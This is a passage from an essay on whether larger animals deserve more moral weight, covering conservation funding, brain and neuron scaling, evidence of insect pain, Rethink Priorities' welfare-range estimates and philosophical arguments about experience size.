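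Later spending reflects many other motives. In *Noah's Ark in a Warming World*, Moore, Stokes and colleagues added up US spending from 1993 to 2016. Chinook salmon and steelhead trout received about a third of the money, and grizzly bears less than 1 per cent. They note that salmon and their relatives are unusual among endangered species in having great commercial and recreational value. They found no clear difference between mammals and other vertebrates after allowing for factors such as the area a species lives in. But their model implies that a mammal species gets about seven times as much as an otherwise similar invertebrate species. They did not include body size, so they can't say whether it explains any of that gap.

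Conservation funding worldwide is also uneven. Benoit Guénard of the University of Hong Kong and his colleagues examined more than 14,000 projects from 1992 to 2016, worth nearly $2 billion in total. According to Science Media Centre Spain's *Conservation efforts focus on a few popular species* (2025), 83 per cent of the money went to vertebrates and 6.6 per cent to invertebrates. Plant Based News' *Conservation Funding Prioritizes Large Mammals Over More Threatened Species, Study Finds* reports that large mammals make up a third of threatened mammals but received 86 per cent of the funding for mammals. Relative to their share of threatened mammals, large mammals therefore received about 12 times as much as small ones. Part of this gap may again be due to the higher cost of protecting an elephant than a bat.

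### Emblems and donation boxes

Charities often raise money with a flagship species, an appealing animal used as a campaign's emblem. Frynta and colleagues cite a 2012 study by Smith and others, which found that conservation groups most often choose large mammals with forward-facing eyes. Mongabay's *Public decides worth of endangered species based on looks first and science last* (2008) reports that Berta Martin combined 60 surveys of what people would pay to protect a species and found that eye size was the best predictor of support.

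Fundraisers choose emblem species they expect donors to like, so the choice of a tiger is only indirect evidence of what donors like. *Conservation prioritization can resolve the flagship species conundrum* distinguishes campaigns that help the emblem species directly from those that protect the land or sea where it lives. Money raised with a picture of a tiger may therefore go to protecting a forest, including its beetles, rather than directly to tigers.

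An appealing animal can raise more money alone than when paired with another species. Frynta and colleagues describe a study in which people offered more to conserve otters than water voles, and more for otters alone than for a programme covering both. If people were adding up the value of the two species, including the voles could not have lowered their offers. Frynta and colleagues suggest that the less attractive voles may have put people off, or that the combined message may have been more complicated.

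Donors don't always prefer the larger animal. In *Explicit Not Implicit Preferences Predict Conservation Intentions for Endangered Species and Biomes* (2017), Echeverri, Callahan and colleagues asked 55 Canadian students about four endangered species. The students said they liked the sea otter best, ahead of the much larger caribou. The more they liked a species, the more they said they would give. In *A scoping review into the impact of animal imagery on pro-environmental outcomes* (2019), Thomas-Walters, McNulty and Veríssimo mention a Swiss city where a small beetle, the clover stem weevil, beat the great spotted woodpecker as the emblem of a hypothetical project. They attribute the result to the weevil's familiarity and its usefulness in the ecosystem.

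In 25 real fundraising campaigns, neither appeal nor familiarity predicted how much shoppers gave, and shoppers gave no more for species that lived in their own state. *Why do people donate to conservation?* (Veríssimo, Campbell and colleagues, 2018) analysed the campaigns, which the Australian Geographic Society ran one after another in 34 of its shops. Each had a poster and a donation box beside the till, and 20 were about a single species. To measure appeal and familiarity, the researchers showed the campaign photographs to 122 Australians online.

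Larger animals raised slightly more per purchase, but this is weak evidence of a preference for larger animals. The statistical model that best fitted the donations included only the date and left out body mass, because donations rose over the five and a half years whatever the species. Each species also had just one campaign, so the effect of a good poster or a good season could easily be mistaken for an effect of the animal. The campaign for the Mary River turtle raised 17 Australian cents per purchase and the one for the tiny corroboree frog raised 3 cents, but the campaigns differed in more than the size of the animal.

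The animals' apparent lack of influence on donations is also hard to interpret. Veríssimo and colleagues suggest that many shoppers may have donated change because they liked the organisation, without reading the poster. Thomas-Walters and colleagues note that in online experiments, where people are more likely to pay attention, appealing animals such as polar bears attract higher donations than unappealing ones such as stoneflies. So people may have preferences among animals that make little difference to their donations when they are busy paying in a shop.

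### Valuing a species and valuing an individual

A donor who gives only to bears may not believe that a bear's death is worse than a fly's. Conservation donors usually pay to keep a species from dying out, and someone can value a species for its rarity, beauty or role in an ecosystem without thinking that its members have more moral weight than other animals.

Suppose a flood threatens two ponds and there is time to protect only one. One holds the last 50 frogs of a rare species, and the other holds 5,000 frogs of a common one. All the frogs have equally good lives and would suffer equally. Someone who cares only about individual frogs protects the 5,000, while someone who cares mainly about species protects the 50. The second person does not have to think that a rare frog feels more pain than a common one or loses more by dying.

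US spending shows the same difference. Donald Coursey of the University of Chicago put the cost of recovery at nearly $5 million for a single Florida panther, according to High Country News. Florida panthers are a small, isolated population of cougars, and hunters can legally shoot cougars in several western states. The money reflects how few panthers are left, not a belief that one panther's life matters far more than one cougar's, since the two animals have much the same body and the same kind of mind. Salmon are an even clearer example, because people spend heavily on saving them partly to keep catching and eating them.

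Donors who give to a species might also be thinking about individual animals. If so, we would expect them to give more when a campaign introduces them to a particular animal. Thomas-Walters and colleagues cite an experiment in which giving animals names and identities did not increase donations. They suggest that people may not believe in an animal like "Rosie the polar bear", so the experiment doesn't prove that donors care only about species.

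Zoo sponsorship comes closer to helping individuals, because most of the money feeds animals that already live in the zoo. *Factors Influencing the Sponsoring of Animals in Slovak Zoos* (Fančovičová, Prokop and colleagues, 2021) examined sponsorship at all four Slovak zoos in 2018. When each species is counted once for every zoo that kept it, 148 of the 984 vertebrates (15 per cent) had sponsors, but only one of the 71 invertebrates did, an emperor scorpion. Mammals received the most money, but among them neither body mass nor kinship with humans nor appeal clearly predicted which species found a sponsor or how much they received.

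Brown bears received €5,050 in total, more than any other mammal among the top ten by average donation, but black swans received €8,100. Nobody sponsored the chimpanzees or orangutans. Fančovičová and colleagues conclude that sponsors do not choose by size, although the analysis of mammals was small enough to miss a modest effect. Sponsors may also have wanted recognition, since the zoo puts their names on a sign in front of the enclosure. They presumably did not expect an animal without a sponsor to starve, so their choices are weak evidence of whose death they would consider worse.

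## What body size shows about brains and minds

Nobody can observe an animal's mind directly, so people might use body size as a clue. Bigger animals tend to have bigger brains, but the link between brain size and strength of feeling is much weaker.

### How brains grow with bodies

Biologists usually describe the relationship between brain and body with a power law:

brain mass = a × (body mass)^b

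The constant a differs between groups of animals, and the exponent b sets how fast brains grow as bodies grow. If b were 1, an animal ten times as heavy would have a brain ten times as heavy. Across eight species from the carnivore order, Jardim-Messeder and colleagues found that b was about 0.61. Their bear weighed 350 kg and their ferrets 0.8 kg, so the bear was 437.5 times as heavy. The formula predicts how much heavier its brain should be:

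437.5^0.608 ≈ 40 times

The bear's brain was 58 times as heavy as the ferret's, at 315 g against 5.4 g. That is more than the formula predicts but far less than the 437.5-fold difference in body weight. The ferret had more than seven times as much brain per kilogram of body.

The number of neurons increases with body size even more slowly than brain mass does, because larger brains tend to have larger neurons. The table uses the exponents from Jardim-Messeder and colleagues to compare two animals in the same group, one ten times as heavy as the other.

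| Group | Brain mass | Neurons in the brain |
|---|---|---|
| Primates | 8.0 times | 6.0 times |
| Carnivores | 4.1 times | 3.1 times |
| Even-toed hoofed mammals | 3.5 times | 2.8 times |

As the table suggests, no single exponent fits all mammals. *Reconsidering the evolution of brain, cognition, and behavior in birds and mammals* concludes from this that a mammal of a given weight has no "expected brain size". Even within a group, the power law may be too simple. *Co-evolutionary dynamics of mammalian brain and body size* reports that the relationship curves, so that the largest mammals have smaller brains than a constant exponent would predict. *Macroevolutionary brain scaling is a microevolutionary metaphenomenon* reports the same curve in birds.

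Breeding can also make an animal's body larger without enlarging its brain. *Cellular scaling rules for the brain of Artiodactyla*, a study of hoofed mammals, reports that the domestic pig has a much heavier body than expected for its brain size, probably because farmers bred it for meat. An estimate of a pig's brain size based on its weight would therefore be too high.

Body size is an even poorer guide within a species. Jardim-Messeder and colleagues examined a 32 kg golden retriever and a 7.45 kg mixed-breed dog. The retriever weighed more than four times as much and had a brain about twice as large, but it had only 46 per cent more neurons in its cerebral cortex. They also report that heavier laboratory mice don't have significantly larger brains, and that mice with larger brains don't necessarily have more neurons. These findings give some support to Pruss's doubts about saving a Great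 Dane before a Chihuahua.

### The bear and the cat

In the carnivore study, the brown bear's cortex weighed 222 g, about nine times as much as a cat's, but had almost exactly the same number of neurons.

| | Cat | Raccoon | Brown bear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Body mass | 4.5 kg | 6.2 kg | 350 kg |
| Cortex mass | 24.2 g | 24.5 g | 222 g |
| Neurons in the cortex | 250 million | 438 million | 251 million |
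| Neurons per milligram of cortex | 10,334 | 18,510 | 1,130 |
| Neurons in the whole brain | 1,215 million | 2,148 million | 9,586 million |

The bear's whole brain still has about eight times as many neurons as the cat's, but nearly all the extra ones are in the cerebellum. Outside the cerebellum, the bear has only 22 per cent more. Weighting animals by body mass would count this bear as 78 cats, while weighting them by neurons in the cortex would count it as one.

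The low count is probably not a laboratory error. The researchers would have counted any neurons the stain missed as non-neuronal cells, but the number of non-neuronal cells was normal for a cortex of that mass. The cortex was also unusually thin for its surface area, which suggests that it once had more neurons and lost them. Jardim-Messeder and colleagues think large carnivores struggle to find enough food to support both a huge body and a cortex full of neurons. Their lion fits this explanation, since it had only about as many cortical neurons as a dog.

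But the researchers had only one bear and one cat. They argue that individuals of a species differ little compared with the differences between species, which is reasonable when comparing a ferret with a lion. It is less reassuring for the bear, because a zoo bear that had lost neurons through age or illness would look much the same as one from a species that normally loses them. Examining more bears would settle whether the loss is normal for the species.

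The comparison between the raccoon and the cat doesn't depend on that bear. Their cortices weigh the same, but the raccoon's has 75 per cent more neurons. Birds can also have densely packed neurons. Rethink Priorities explains that birds tend to have small neurons because they have to stay light enough to fly. Jardim-Messeder and colleagues note that members of the crow family do as well as much larger-brained primates on some tests and have similarly large numbers of neurons in the pallium, the part of the brain that includes the cortex in mammals.

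Brain size is some evidence of ability. In an experiment described by Jardim-Messeder and colleagues, carnivores of many species tried to open a puzzle box. Species with larger brains tended to do better, and so did those with larger brains for their body size. But the box tests problem-solving, and an animal that fails to open it may feel pain as sharply as one that succeeds.

### The ant and the lobster

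Size misleads even more when the animals are distantly related. Suppose that a lobster weighs 500 g and an ant 5 mg. Weighted by body mass, one lobster counts as much as 100,000 ants. But if Vinding is right that ants have more than twice as many neurons as lobsters, a lobster counts for less than half as much as an ant when weighted by neurons.

Ants might not have more neurons than lobsters, because estimates differ by a factor of two even for the fruit fly, one of the most studied insects, and ant species vary a great deal in size. But even if a lobster had ten times as many neurons as an ant, comparing them by weight would still exaggerate the difference by a factor of 10,000.

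A higher neuron count doesn't make an ant more likely to feel anything. *Welfare Range and Probability of Sentience Distributions*, a technical document behind Rethink Priorities' estimates, gives ants an average probability of sentience of 0.30 and crabs, which are much closer relatives of lobsters, 0.43. Both figures are very uncertain, with ranges of 0.03 to 0.58 for ants and 0.08 to 0.85 for crabs. Rethink Priorities treats missing evidence as a reason to doubt sentience, so an animal can also score lower because fewer people have studied it.

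### What small brains can do

Chittka and Niven (2009) argue in *Are bigger brains better?* that brain size may have less to do with intelligence than people suppose. They point out that many insects, despite having very small brains, have a wide range of distinct movements, live in complex societies and solve problems. Honeybees can count, and they can sort similar objects such as human faces into categories, according to *Bigger not necessarily better, when it comes to brains* (2009), a news report on the paper. Neural network models suggest that counting, paying attention and sorting things into categories may each need very few neurons.

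The Oxford Scientist's *Bigger isn't always better* summarises Chittka and Niven's view that large animals use much of their extra brain to control bigger muscles, regulate more body and sense more surface. It also describes a study of 1,400 mammals by Smaers and colleagues, which found that brains had grown only in step with bodies in more than 80 per cent of cases. Live Science's *Bigger Brains Not Always Smarter* quotes a comparison with computers, in which bigger brains are often "bigger hard drives, not necessarily better processors". It gives figures of up to 9 kg and more than 200 billion nerve cells for a whale's brain, compared with about 85 billion nerve cells for a human's. A honeybee's brain weighs about a milligram and has fewer than a million nerve cells.

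If Chittka and Niven are right, a neuron that helps move a bear's leg adds to the bear's neuron count but not necessarily to its mental life. But some of the extra sensing could affect what the animal feels. A bear with a burned paw may feel the place and shape of the burn in more detail than a fly could, though more detail need not mean more pain.

Later experiments have found more abilities in insects. Perry, Barron and Chittka (2017) review evidence of emotional states in insects and of metacognition, an animal's ability to monitor its own knowledge. They caution that it is not yet clear whether insects do these things in simpler ways than vertebrates, and that larger brains may be able to process more information at once.

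In *Can bees stop doing stuff, please?*, Raihani gives an example of behaviour that looks clever but might come from a simpler process. In one experiment, bees solved a problem by moving a ball out of the way to get food. Only bees that had already learned that moving the ball led to a reward succeeded, so they may have relied on a learned association rather than reasoning. Raihani compares this with petrol and electric cars, which both drive but have very different engines. The comparison is a good reason not to infer humanlike experience from humanlike behaviour, but it doesn't suggest that bees have no experience, because people also learn many things by association and feel pain while doing so.

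### Evidence of pain in insects

Nociceptors, the nerve cells that detect harmful heat, pressure or chemicals, can trigger a reflex without the animal feeling pain. To judge whether an animal feels pain, researchers therefore look for signs that it uses signals from these cells for more than reflexes.

Knutsson (2015), in *The Moral Importance of Invertebrates Such as Insects*, collects several such signs. Fruit flies have nociceptors, and there is evidence that the signals reach the learning centres of the insect brain. Flies also learn to avoid a smell that came before an electric shock. In another experiment, flies moved from the dark end of a tube towards the light, but stopped when researchers heated the middle. More of them crossed the hot section after receiving painkillers that work in rats. Morphine also made cockroaches stay longer in the heat.

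None of these results proves that insects feel pain. A machine could learn to avoid a smell, and a drug could reduce a fly's reaction to heat by weakening the signal from its nociceptors, even if the signal never produced a feeling. But the painkiller experiment does show that flies share some of the chemistry that controls pain in mammals.

Knutsson also reports how insects fared on 17 criteria for pain that Sneddon and colleagues drew up, such as guarding an injury and giving up something valuable to get a painkiller. Eight of the criteria were met by at least one insect species and two by none, while the evidence on the other seven was inconclusive. The total of eight may overstate how many criteria any single species meets, since different species may meet different ones. These results reflect the evidence as of about 2015.

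Some philosophers think insects have experiences but don't suffer. Michael Tye holds that honeybees are conscious but that suffering requires an awareness of one's own pain, which simple animals lack. Knutsson replies that a pain could be just as intense for an animal that can't reflect on it. Bernard Rollin goes further and argues that an animal aware only of the present can't look forward to the end of its pain, so the pain may be all it experiences.

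If insects feel pain, natural selection gives us a reason to think that not all of it is faint. Pain presumably evolved to make animals avoid harm, and a pain too weak to change an animal's behavior would be useless. Knutsson credits this argument to the philosopher Oscar Horta and calls it non-decisive. One weakness is that a faint pain might be enough to change an insect's behavior if its other urges were even fainter.

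### Whether small animals experience time faster

A light that flashes quickly enough looks steady. The flash rate at which this happens is called the critical flicker fusion threshold, and animals with a higher threshold can see faster changes. Healy, McNally and colleagues (2013), in *Metabolic rate and body size are linked with perception of temporal information*, compared thresholds across vertebrates. Smaller animals and those with faster metabolisms tended to have higher thresholds. The researchers had expected this because such animals can also respond faster.

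*Ultra-Rapid Vision in Birds* used a model based on those results to predict thresholds of 95 to 97 flashes per second for three songbirds weighing 11 to 15 g. If we assume a round figure of 60 for a human, the birds' vision is about 1.6 times as fast. If all their experience ran faster by the same amount, a minute of pain would last as long for a bird as about 95 seconds would for a person. Small animals would then deserve more weight for each minute of pain than their other traits suggest, which is the opposite of the usual ranking.

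There are good reasons to doubt that experience speeds up in this way. The threshold measures vision, and fast vision doesn't imply a fast sense of pain. *A Mechanism of Synaptic Clock Underlying Subjective Time Perception* reports the current view that the brain has no single clock, and that different areas keep time for different tasks. The threshold also depends on the brightness of the light, but nobody thinks dimming the lights shortens an injured animal's pain. It varies between individuals too, as *The speed of sight* documents, and few people would conclude that someone with faster vision suffers more in an hour of toothache.

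Jason Schukraft, who studied the question for Rethink Priorities, thought there was about a 70 per cent chance that animals differ in their rate of experience in a way that matters morally. He gave only about a 40 per cent chance that the flicker threshold roughly tracks that rate, even under ideal conditions. Healy and colleagues found their correlation among vertebrates, so applying it to a fly requires a further guess.

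### How Rethink Priorities estimates welfare ranges

No one can measure how intensely an animal feels, so Rethink Priorities looked for traits that might correlate with intensity. The researchers began with theories of what pleasure and pain are for. These feelings might help an animal recognize what is good or bad for it, choose between options, or learn. They then listed more than 90 traits that could be signs of these functions and searched the scientific literature for evidence of each trait in 11 farmed species.

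A simplified example with invented numbers shows how the traits become an estimate. Suppose the list has ten traits, humans have all ten and chickens have six. If every trait counts equally, a chicken's welfare range is 0.6 of a human's, assuming that chickens are sentient. If the chance that they are sentient is 80 per cent, the adjusted figure is:

0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48

The actual calculation used several models that count the traits in different ways. Because it is often unclear whether an animal has a trait, the researchers ran simulations that drew each answer at random, weighted by how likely it seemed. They also adjusted for flicker thresholds, but made the adjustment smaller to reflect Schukraft's doubts.

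The group published its first estimates in 2023. Its most recent figures are in the book *Weighing Animal Welfare*, edited by Bob Fischer. In the table, the human range is 1.

| Animal | 2023 median | 2023 mean | Mean in the book |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pig | 0.515 | 0.484 | 0.44 |
| Chicken | 0.332 | 0.326 | 0.40 |
| Carp | 0.089 | 0.175 | 0.24 |
| Black soldier fly | 0.013 | 0.044 | 0.073 |

(The 2023 means come from the technical document, whose medians differ slightly from the ones here.)

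Comparisons between species depend heavily on which figures are used. The rough estimate that 40 fruit flies in the worst pain they can feel equal one bear is based on the ratio between the 2023 medians for soldier flies and pigs, used as stand-ins for fruit flies and bears. Using the 2023 means would lower the number to 11 flies, and using the means in the book would lower it to six.

The estimates for a single species are just as uncertain. In 2023 Rethink Priorities' estimates for pigs ran from 0.005 to 1.031. It was more confident about some broad statements. Assuming that the animals are sentient and that welfare consists only of pleasant and unpleasant experiences, it gave a 65 per cent chance that the welfare ranges of the farmed vertebrates it studied are within a factor of ten of the human range. It gave a 60 per cent chance that the invertebrates' welfare ranges are within a factor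 of 100 of those vertebrates' ranges.

### Why the group does not simply count neurons

Neuron counts would give a very different answer. A human has about 86 billion neurons and a chicken about 220 million, so weighting by neurons would make a chicken's welfare range 1/390 of a human's, or about 0.003. The book's figure for chickens is more than 150 times as high. It would fit a rule on which welfare range rises with roughly the 0.15 power of the number of neurons:

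(1/390)^0.15 ≈ 0.41

Under that rule, an animal with ten times as many neurons has a welfare range only about 1.4 times as large.

Adam Shriver, who wrote the group's report on the subject, doubts that the number of neurons is a good measure of how intensely an animal feels. In some brain-scan studies, people who are more sensitive to pain have a thicker cortex in a particular region, but in others, more pain is associated with less brain volume. Scans can't yet reliably identify pain across all conditions, and the pattern of activity seems to matter more than the number of active neurons. Intelligence might even make pain easier to bear, because a person can understand that it will end soon.

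Shriver accepts that an animal needs some minimum number of neurons to feel pain. But bees can use one sense to recognise an object they know through another, and they appear to play. Scientists once thought such abilities needed a large brain, so he thinks it better to test animals for the relevant abilities than to guess at them from neuron counts. The Rethink Priorities report recommends using neuron counts as one measure among several. Its critics reply that counts are available for many more species than tests of ability are, which helps in comparing little-studied animals. A separate philosophical question is whether more neurons could make an experience count for more without making it feel more intense.

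### Objections to the estimates

*Welfare comparisons within and across species* raises a problem for any method of this kind. Suppose an injured pig squeals and an injured carp does not. The carp may feel less pain, or it may feel as much and show it differently, and we can't tell which from the behaviour alone. Comparing more traits doesn't solve the problem, because someone still has to assume how each trait relates to feeling in each species.

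The list also treats each trait as either present or absent, although many come in degrees. Humans and chickens both care for their young, for example, but in very different ways. Rethink Priorities accepts this criticism but says it found no way to score the differences without building in a bias towards humans.

Missing evidence may distort the results as well. Rethink Priorities' *The Welfare Range Table* reports that studies rarely show an animal lacks a trait, and that many of the least-studied traits are emotional. The group counts an unknown trait against the animal, which lowers the estimates for neglected species. It suspects that carp and salmon score below pigs and chickens largely because of a lack of research. This scoring method may offset researchers' tendency to publish mostly what animals can do, which a critic could say makes the estimates too high.

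Other critics deny that welfare ranges differ in this way. Višak argues in *Capacity for Welfare across Species* that animals have the same capacity for welfare whatever their cognitive abilities. If she is right, a sentient fly's life can go as well or as badly for the fly as a human's can for the human, and differences in mental abilities don't show differences in welfare range.

The published ranges reflect uncertainty about the method's inputs but not about whether the method is right, so they don't cover these disagreements, and the true uncertainty is wider. Fischer has said that he regrets leading with the individual estimates. In *New Open Access Book*, his announcement of *Weighing Animal Welfare*, he stands by the more general claim that many farmed animals can probably feel pains not much less intense than those humans can feel.

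The method doesn't use body size, and the results don't closely follow size. A pig weighs many times as much as a chicken, but their welfare ranges in the book are almost the same. In the 2023 estimates, bees scored slightly higher (0.071) than salmon (0.056). Rethink Priorities finds this hard to believe, but kept the result because the two ranges overlap heavily and it had no principled way to change the scores.

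## Arguments over whether a larger animal has more to lose

Comparing two individuals with the same kind of mind tests whether body mass matters in itself. If moral weight were proportional to body mass, the death of a 100 kg woman would be twice as bad as the death of a 50 kg woman of the same age, and a burn on the heavier woman's hand would matter twice as much. Hardly anyone would accept this. Someone could reply that the rule applies only between species, but they would then have to explain why mass matters between a bear and a fly but not between two women.

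People who think larger animals deserve more moral weight don't usually base this on body mass itself. *Experience size*, a 2024 forum essay, argues that larger animals may have larger experiences, but it accepts that fat and muscle add nothing to the nerves that sense pain or the brain that processes their signals. An arm that has grown thicker should therefore feel about as uncomfortable in an ice bath as before.

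Apparent size matters even less. A person in the street looks as small as an ant from a high window, but if she breaks her leg, it hurts as much as it would if the observer were beside her. In his essay on Reducing Suffering, Tomasik notes that insects start to seem more real to people who see them close up, although the insects haven't changed. These cases show that the feeling that something tiny matters less can be mistaken. They don't prove that real size is irrelevant, since a bear is larger than a fly at any distance.

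Tomasik also compares a computer built of Lego with a microscopic one that performs the same operations. He thinks that if such machines could have minds, the two should count about equally, because they would behave identically when connected to the same robot body.

### Large animals need more resources

The best defence of weighting animals by body mass appeals to the resources they need. Suppose that the food and space one person needs could support ten million ants, and that a planner wants to produce as much welfare as possible. If a contented ant counts as much as a contented person, the planner gets ten million times as much welfare from supporting ants. The planner would gradually have to replace people with ants, and then ants with even smaller animals.

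Giving ants a somewhat lower weight doesn't prevent this. Suppose the planner weights animals by the logarithm of their number of synapses, the connections between neurons. A human with about 10^14 synapses scores 14, and an ant with about 10^8 scores 8. For the same resources:

10,000,000 ants × 8 = 80,000,000, compared with 14 for one person

The planner has a reason to replace people with ants unless a person counts at least ten million times as much as an ant. To avoid also giving the planner a reason to replace small animals with large ones, moral weight has to rise in proportion to the resources each animal needs, for which body mass is a rough guide.

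Body weight is only a rough guide to how much food an animal needs, because food needs rise more slowly than weight. A 200 kg bear weighs 200 million times as much as a 1 mg fly, but if the 0.72-power rule for mammals also held for insects, it would need only about 950,000 times as much food.

The more serious problem is that this argument concerns how to share resources, not how bad a death is. A patient on dialysis uses far more resources than a healthy person, but this doesn't make her death worse or her headaches more important. Likewise, weights chosen to produce an acceptable division of land are not evidence of what an ant feels. The planner could also protect people by reserving land for them or refusing to sacrifice existing people to make room for ants, without assuming that an ant's burn matters ten million times less than a person's.

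The argument raises a real problem for anyone who gives tiny animals equal weight and also wants to maximise total welfare. But the problem depends on adding up welfare across individuals, which is a separate question from how much any one animal has to lose.

### Arguments for giving larger brains more weight

Tomasik describes an argument by Robert Wiblin, who imagines a mouse and a "Mouse+" with the same brain plus a lot of extra machinery. Mouse+ can do everything the mouse can do and more. If the mouse's mind has some value, the extra abilities should presumably have some value too.

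This is plausible, but it doesn't establish how much they count for, or for which harms. If the extra machinery lets Mouse+ plan for next year, Mouse+ may have more to lose by dying than the mouse does, even if a burned paw hurts them equally. The argument also doesn't apply directly to bears and flies, because a bear's brain is not a fly's brain with parts added, and a fly can do some things a bear can't, such as steer in flight.

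The philosopher Peter Vallentyne argues that humans presumably have a much greater capacity for pleasure and pain than mice, because they have more of the relevant neurons, receptors and chemical messengers. Tomasik notes that humans have roughly a thousand times as many neurons as rodents, and that their "hedonic hotspots", brain regions involved in pleasure, take up about a cubic centimetre, compared with a cubic millimetre in rodents. A human brain therefore does more of the same kind of processing at once. But a larger hotspot might let an animal distinguish more kinds of pleasure without making any of them stronger, and brain scans have not shown that people with more brain tissue feel more pain.

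Thought experiments about dividing a brain are meant to settle the matter without this evidence. In one of Tomasik's, a scientist moves half of someone's brain into another body, and both halves rewire themselves until the two resulting people can live normal lives. Each would legally have a vote, and most of us would think the two together deserve more concern than the original person did, though perhaps not twice as much. If moral weight were proportional to the number of neurons, the operation would leave the total moral weight unchanged.

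A supporter of brain size could reply that the original brain must have been worth nearly two people all along, since it contained enough material for two. But what a brain could be made into is different from what it is now. Tomasik points out that a universe containing one tiny creature with a stubbed toe could be rearranged to contain an enormous number of such creatures, but this doesn't make the one stubbed toe a catastrophe.

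### The insulated computer

The philosopher Nick Bostrom examines a cleaner division in *Quantity of Experience* (Bostrom, 2006). Suppose a computer runs a program that has conscious experiences, and someone slides a thin sheet of insulation lengthwise through every wire, memory cell and logic gate. Each half carries the same signals as before, so two thinner computers now run the same program side by side.

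One could argue from this case that size matters:

1. Sliding in the insulation changes none of the signals, so the total amount of experience stays the same.
2. There are now two computers, and each is having half of that experience.
3. The original computer, which was twice as thick, therefore had twice as much experience as either of the thin ones.

Bostrom rejects the first step. Before the insulation was added, if something had blocked the upper half of a wire, the current would have flowed around it through the lower half, so the two halves could not have run separate computations. The insulation made this possible, because changing the input to one half would no longer affect the other. He concludes that adding the insulation turned one mind into two. On this view the amount of experience doubles, and each thin computer has as much as the thick one did.

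His answer seems better than the argument for size, because a mind depends on what its parts would do in other circumstances as well as on the signals they actually carry. But it has a strange consequence if the insulation leaks and signals sometimes cross at random. The halves are then neither fully joined nor fully separate, and Bostrom suggests that there could be a fractional number of minds. If some large brains had nearly independent parts, counting by head would be harder than it looks.

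The example concerns thicker wires, not more of them, so it applies to only some comparisons between animals. One is the cat and the brown bear, whose cortex had about as many neurons as the cat's but weighed nine times as much. If Bostrom is right, the extra mass alone gives the bear no more experience. His argument doesn't settle whether an animal with many more neurons, arranged to do different things, has more experience than one with few.

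### Larger experiences

The main idea of *Experience size* is that two pains can be equally intense while one takes up more of what an animal feels. The essay uses "experience" for everything one individual feels at a single moment, including sights, sounds and sensations from the whole body. When a woman gains sight in a blind eye, her visual field grows, because she sees more and what she already saw doesn't shrink to make room. The essay suggests that one animal's whole experience can likewise be larger than another's.

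Size would then affect how bad a pain is. Two aching arms are worse than one, even if neither arm hurts more than it would alone. On the simplest version of the view, the welfare in a moment is the sum of how good or bad each part of the field feels. In an invented example, a bear's field has 100 equal parts and a fly's has one, and every part of both feels pain at an intensity of 5:

Bear: 100 × −5 = −500

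Fly: 1 × −5 = −5

The pain is equally intense for the bear and the smaller animal, but the bear's total pain is 100 times as bad. If this is right, a study that compares only the intensity of animals' feelings could greatly overstate how much small animals have at stake.

*Experience size* applies this idea to patients in whom surgeons have cut the main bundle of nerve fibres between the two halves of the brain. It assumes that this produces two streams of experience, each covering about half of the body. Bob Fischer of Rethink Priorities thinks each stream has almost the same capacity for suffering as the whole brain had, perhaps 0.99 of it, which would make an ice bath about 1.98 times as bad for such a patient as for someone with an undivided brain. *Experience size* argues that it would be about 0.99 times as bad, because the patient has twice as many experiences but each is half the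 size.

The essay questions whether cutting a brain in two would nearly double the suffering. If dividing a brain kept adding welfare, the total would rise with each cut and then fall to zero, since separate neurons feel nothing. But many things work like this. A theatre company may put on twice as many plays if it splits in two, but none if it splits into single actors.

One commenter raised the stronger objection that pain has a location, but its unpleasantness may not be spread over the body in the same way. If the brain produces one overall feeling of unpleasantness, a larger field would contain more sensations without containing more suffering. The essay's author replied that people plainly feel pain in one hand and not the other. The commenter answered that attention could explain this by drawing a person towards the hurt hand. Neither had evidence to settle whether unpleasantness itself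 comes in parts.

The view also has consequences that many people would reject. It implies that a full-body ice bath is less bad for someone who has just lost an arm than for someone with both arms, at least until the brain adapts. That may be acceptable, since there is one less arm to feel cold. It would be harder to accept that a small field makes all of a person's pains matter less, but the essay doesn't claim this, because a headache fills the same part of both people's fields.

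It's also unclear whether the field grows with body size. Rabbits have eyes on the sides of their heads and can see more of their surroundings at once than bears can. Without a way to measure the rest of the field, the idea shows only how a bear's pain could be worse than an equally intense pain in a fly.

### A pain can fill a small mind

Tomasik suggests that the strength of a pain depends on the other signals in the same brain. In Tomasik's example, a stubbed toe may activate more nerve cells in a person than a fatal electric shock does in a fruit fly, yet the stubbed toe is trivial to the person, while the shock may be the most overwhelming thing the fly could feel.

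He develops the point with two characters. Harry is exercising to music when 500 nerve cells signal pain in his knee. His brain is also producing 500 signals of enjoyment, so he isn't sure whether to stop. When the pain falls to 50 signals, he decides his knee hardly hurts and carries on. Sam, a snail, has five signals of enjoyment as he approaches something attractive. An experimenter then gives him a shock that produces 50 pain signals, and he recoils at once. Both have 50 pain signals, but only Sam's outweigh everything else he feels.

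Carl Shulman replied to Tomasik that if all Harry's pleasures and pains became ten times weaker, he could still make choices, but he would remember his earlier feelings as stronger and more important. If that's right, a feeling can control behaviour completely and still be faint by some absolute standard. Tomasik answers that Sam would say the same about his own past if his feelings became ten times weaker, so Harry's memories don't show that his feelings were stronger than Sam's.

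But a purely relative standard leads to absurd results. Computer processors contain a circuit that guesses which instruction will come next. If this circuit counted as an agent with only two possible outcomes, every wrong guess would be the worst thing that could happen to it, yet nobody thinks that is as bad as a zebra being eaten alive. We could exclude the circuit because it feels nothing, but a very simple animal with only two feelings would raise the same problem. *Experience size* similarly replies that even the most overwhelming pain a fly can feel may be less bad if the fly has less experience to be overwhelmed.

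The relative standard is therefore incomplete, but it still gives a good reason not to assume that an animal with few pain signals barely minds what is happening to it.

### A large brain is not many small ones

Even if a rat's brain has as many neurons as 1,000 insect brains, it doesn't follow that an injured rat suffers as much as 1,000 injured insects, because most of the rat's brain isn't doing what an insect's brain does. When the rat hurts its foot, the parts that process smells or control its breathing may carry on much as before, but an insect with a brain the size of one of those parts would use some of it to respond to its own injury.

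Tomasik compares small brains to start-ups, where each employee does a lot, and large brains to corporations, where whole departments do one job. He gives several reasons to think small brains do more per neuron. Evolution has had to fit insects' abilities into very little space, large brains contain more duplication, and a smaller share of a large brain may be involved in pain.

Counts of animals' distinct behaviours give some support to the claim about efficiency. Researchers have listed 59 for honeybee workers, 22 for North American moose, 44 for De Brazza's monkeys and 123 for bottlenose dolphins. These numbers depend on what counts as one behaviour. The bees' list, for example, includes removing dead bees from the hive and biting intruders. A long list doesn't show that an animal has strong feelings. But if abilities rose in proportion to neurons, we wouldn't expect a bee's list to be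 longer than a moose's.

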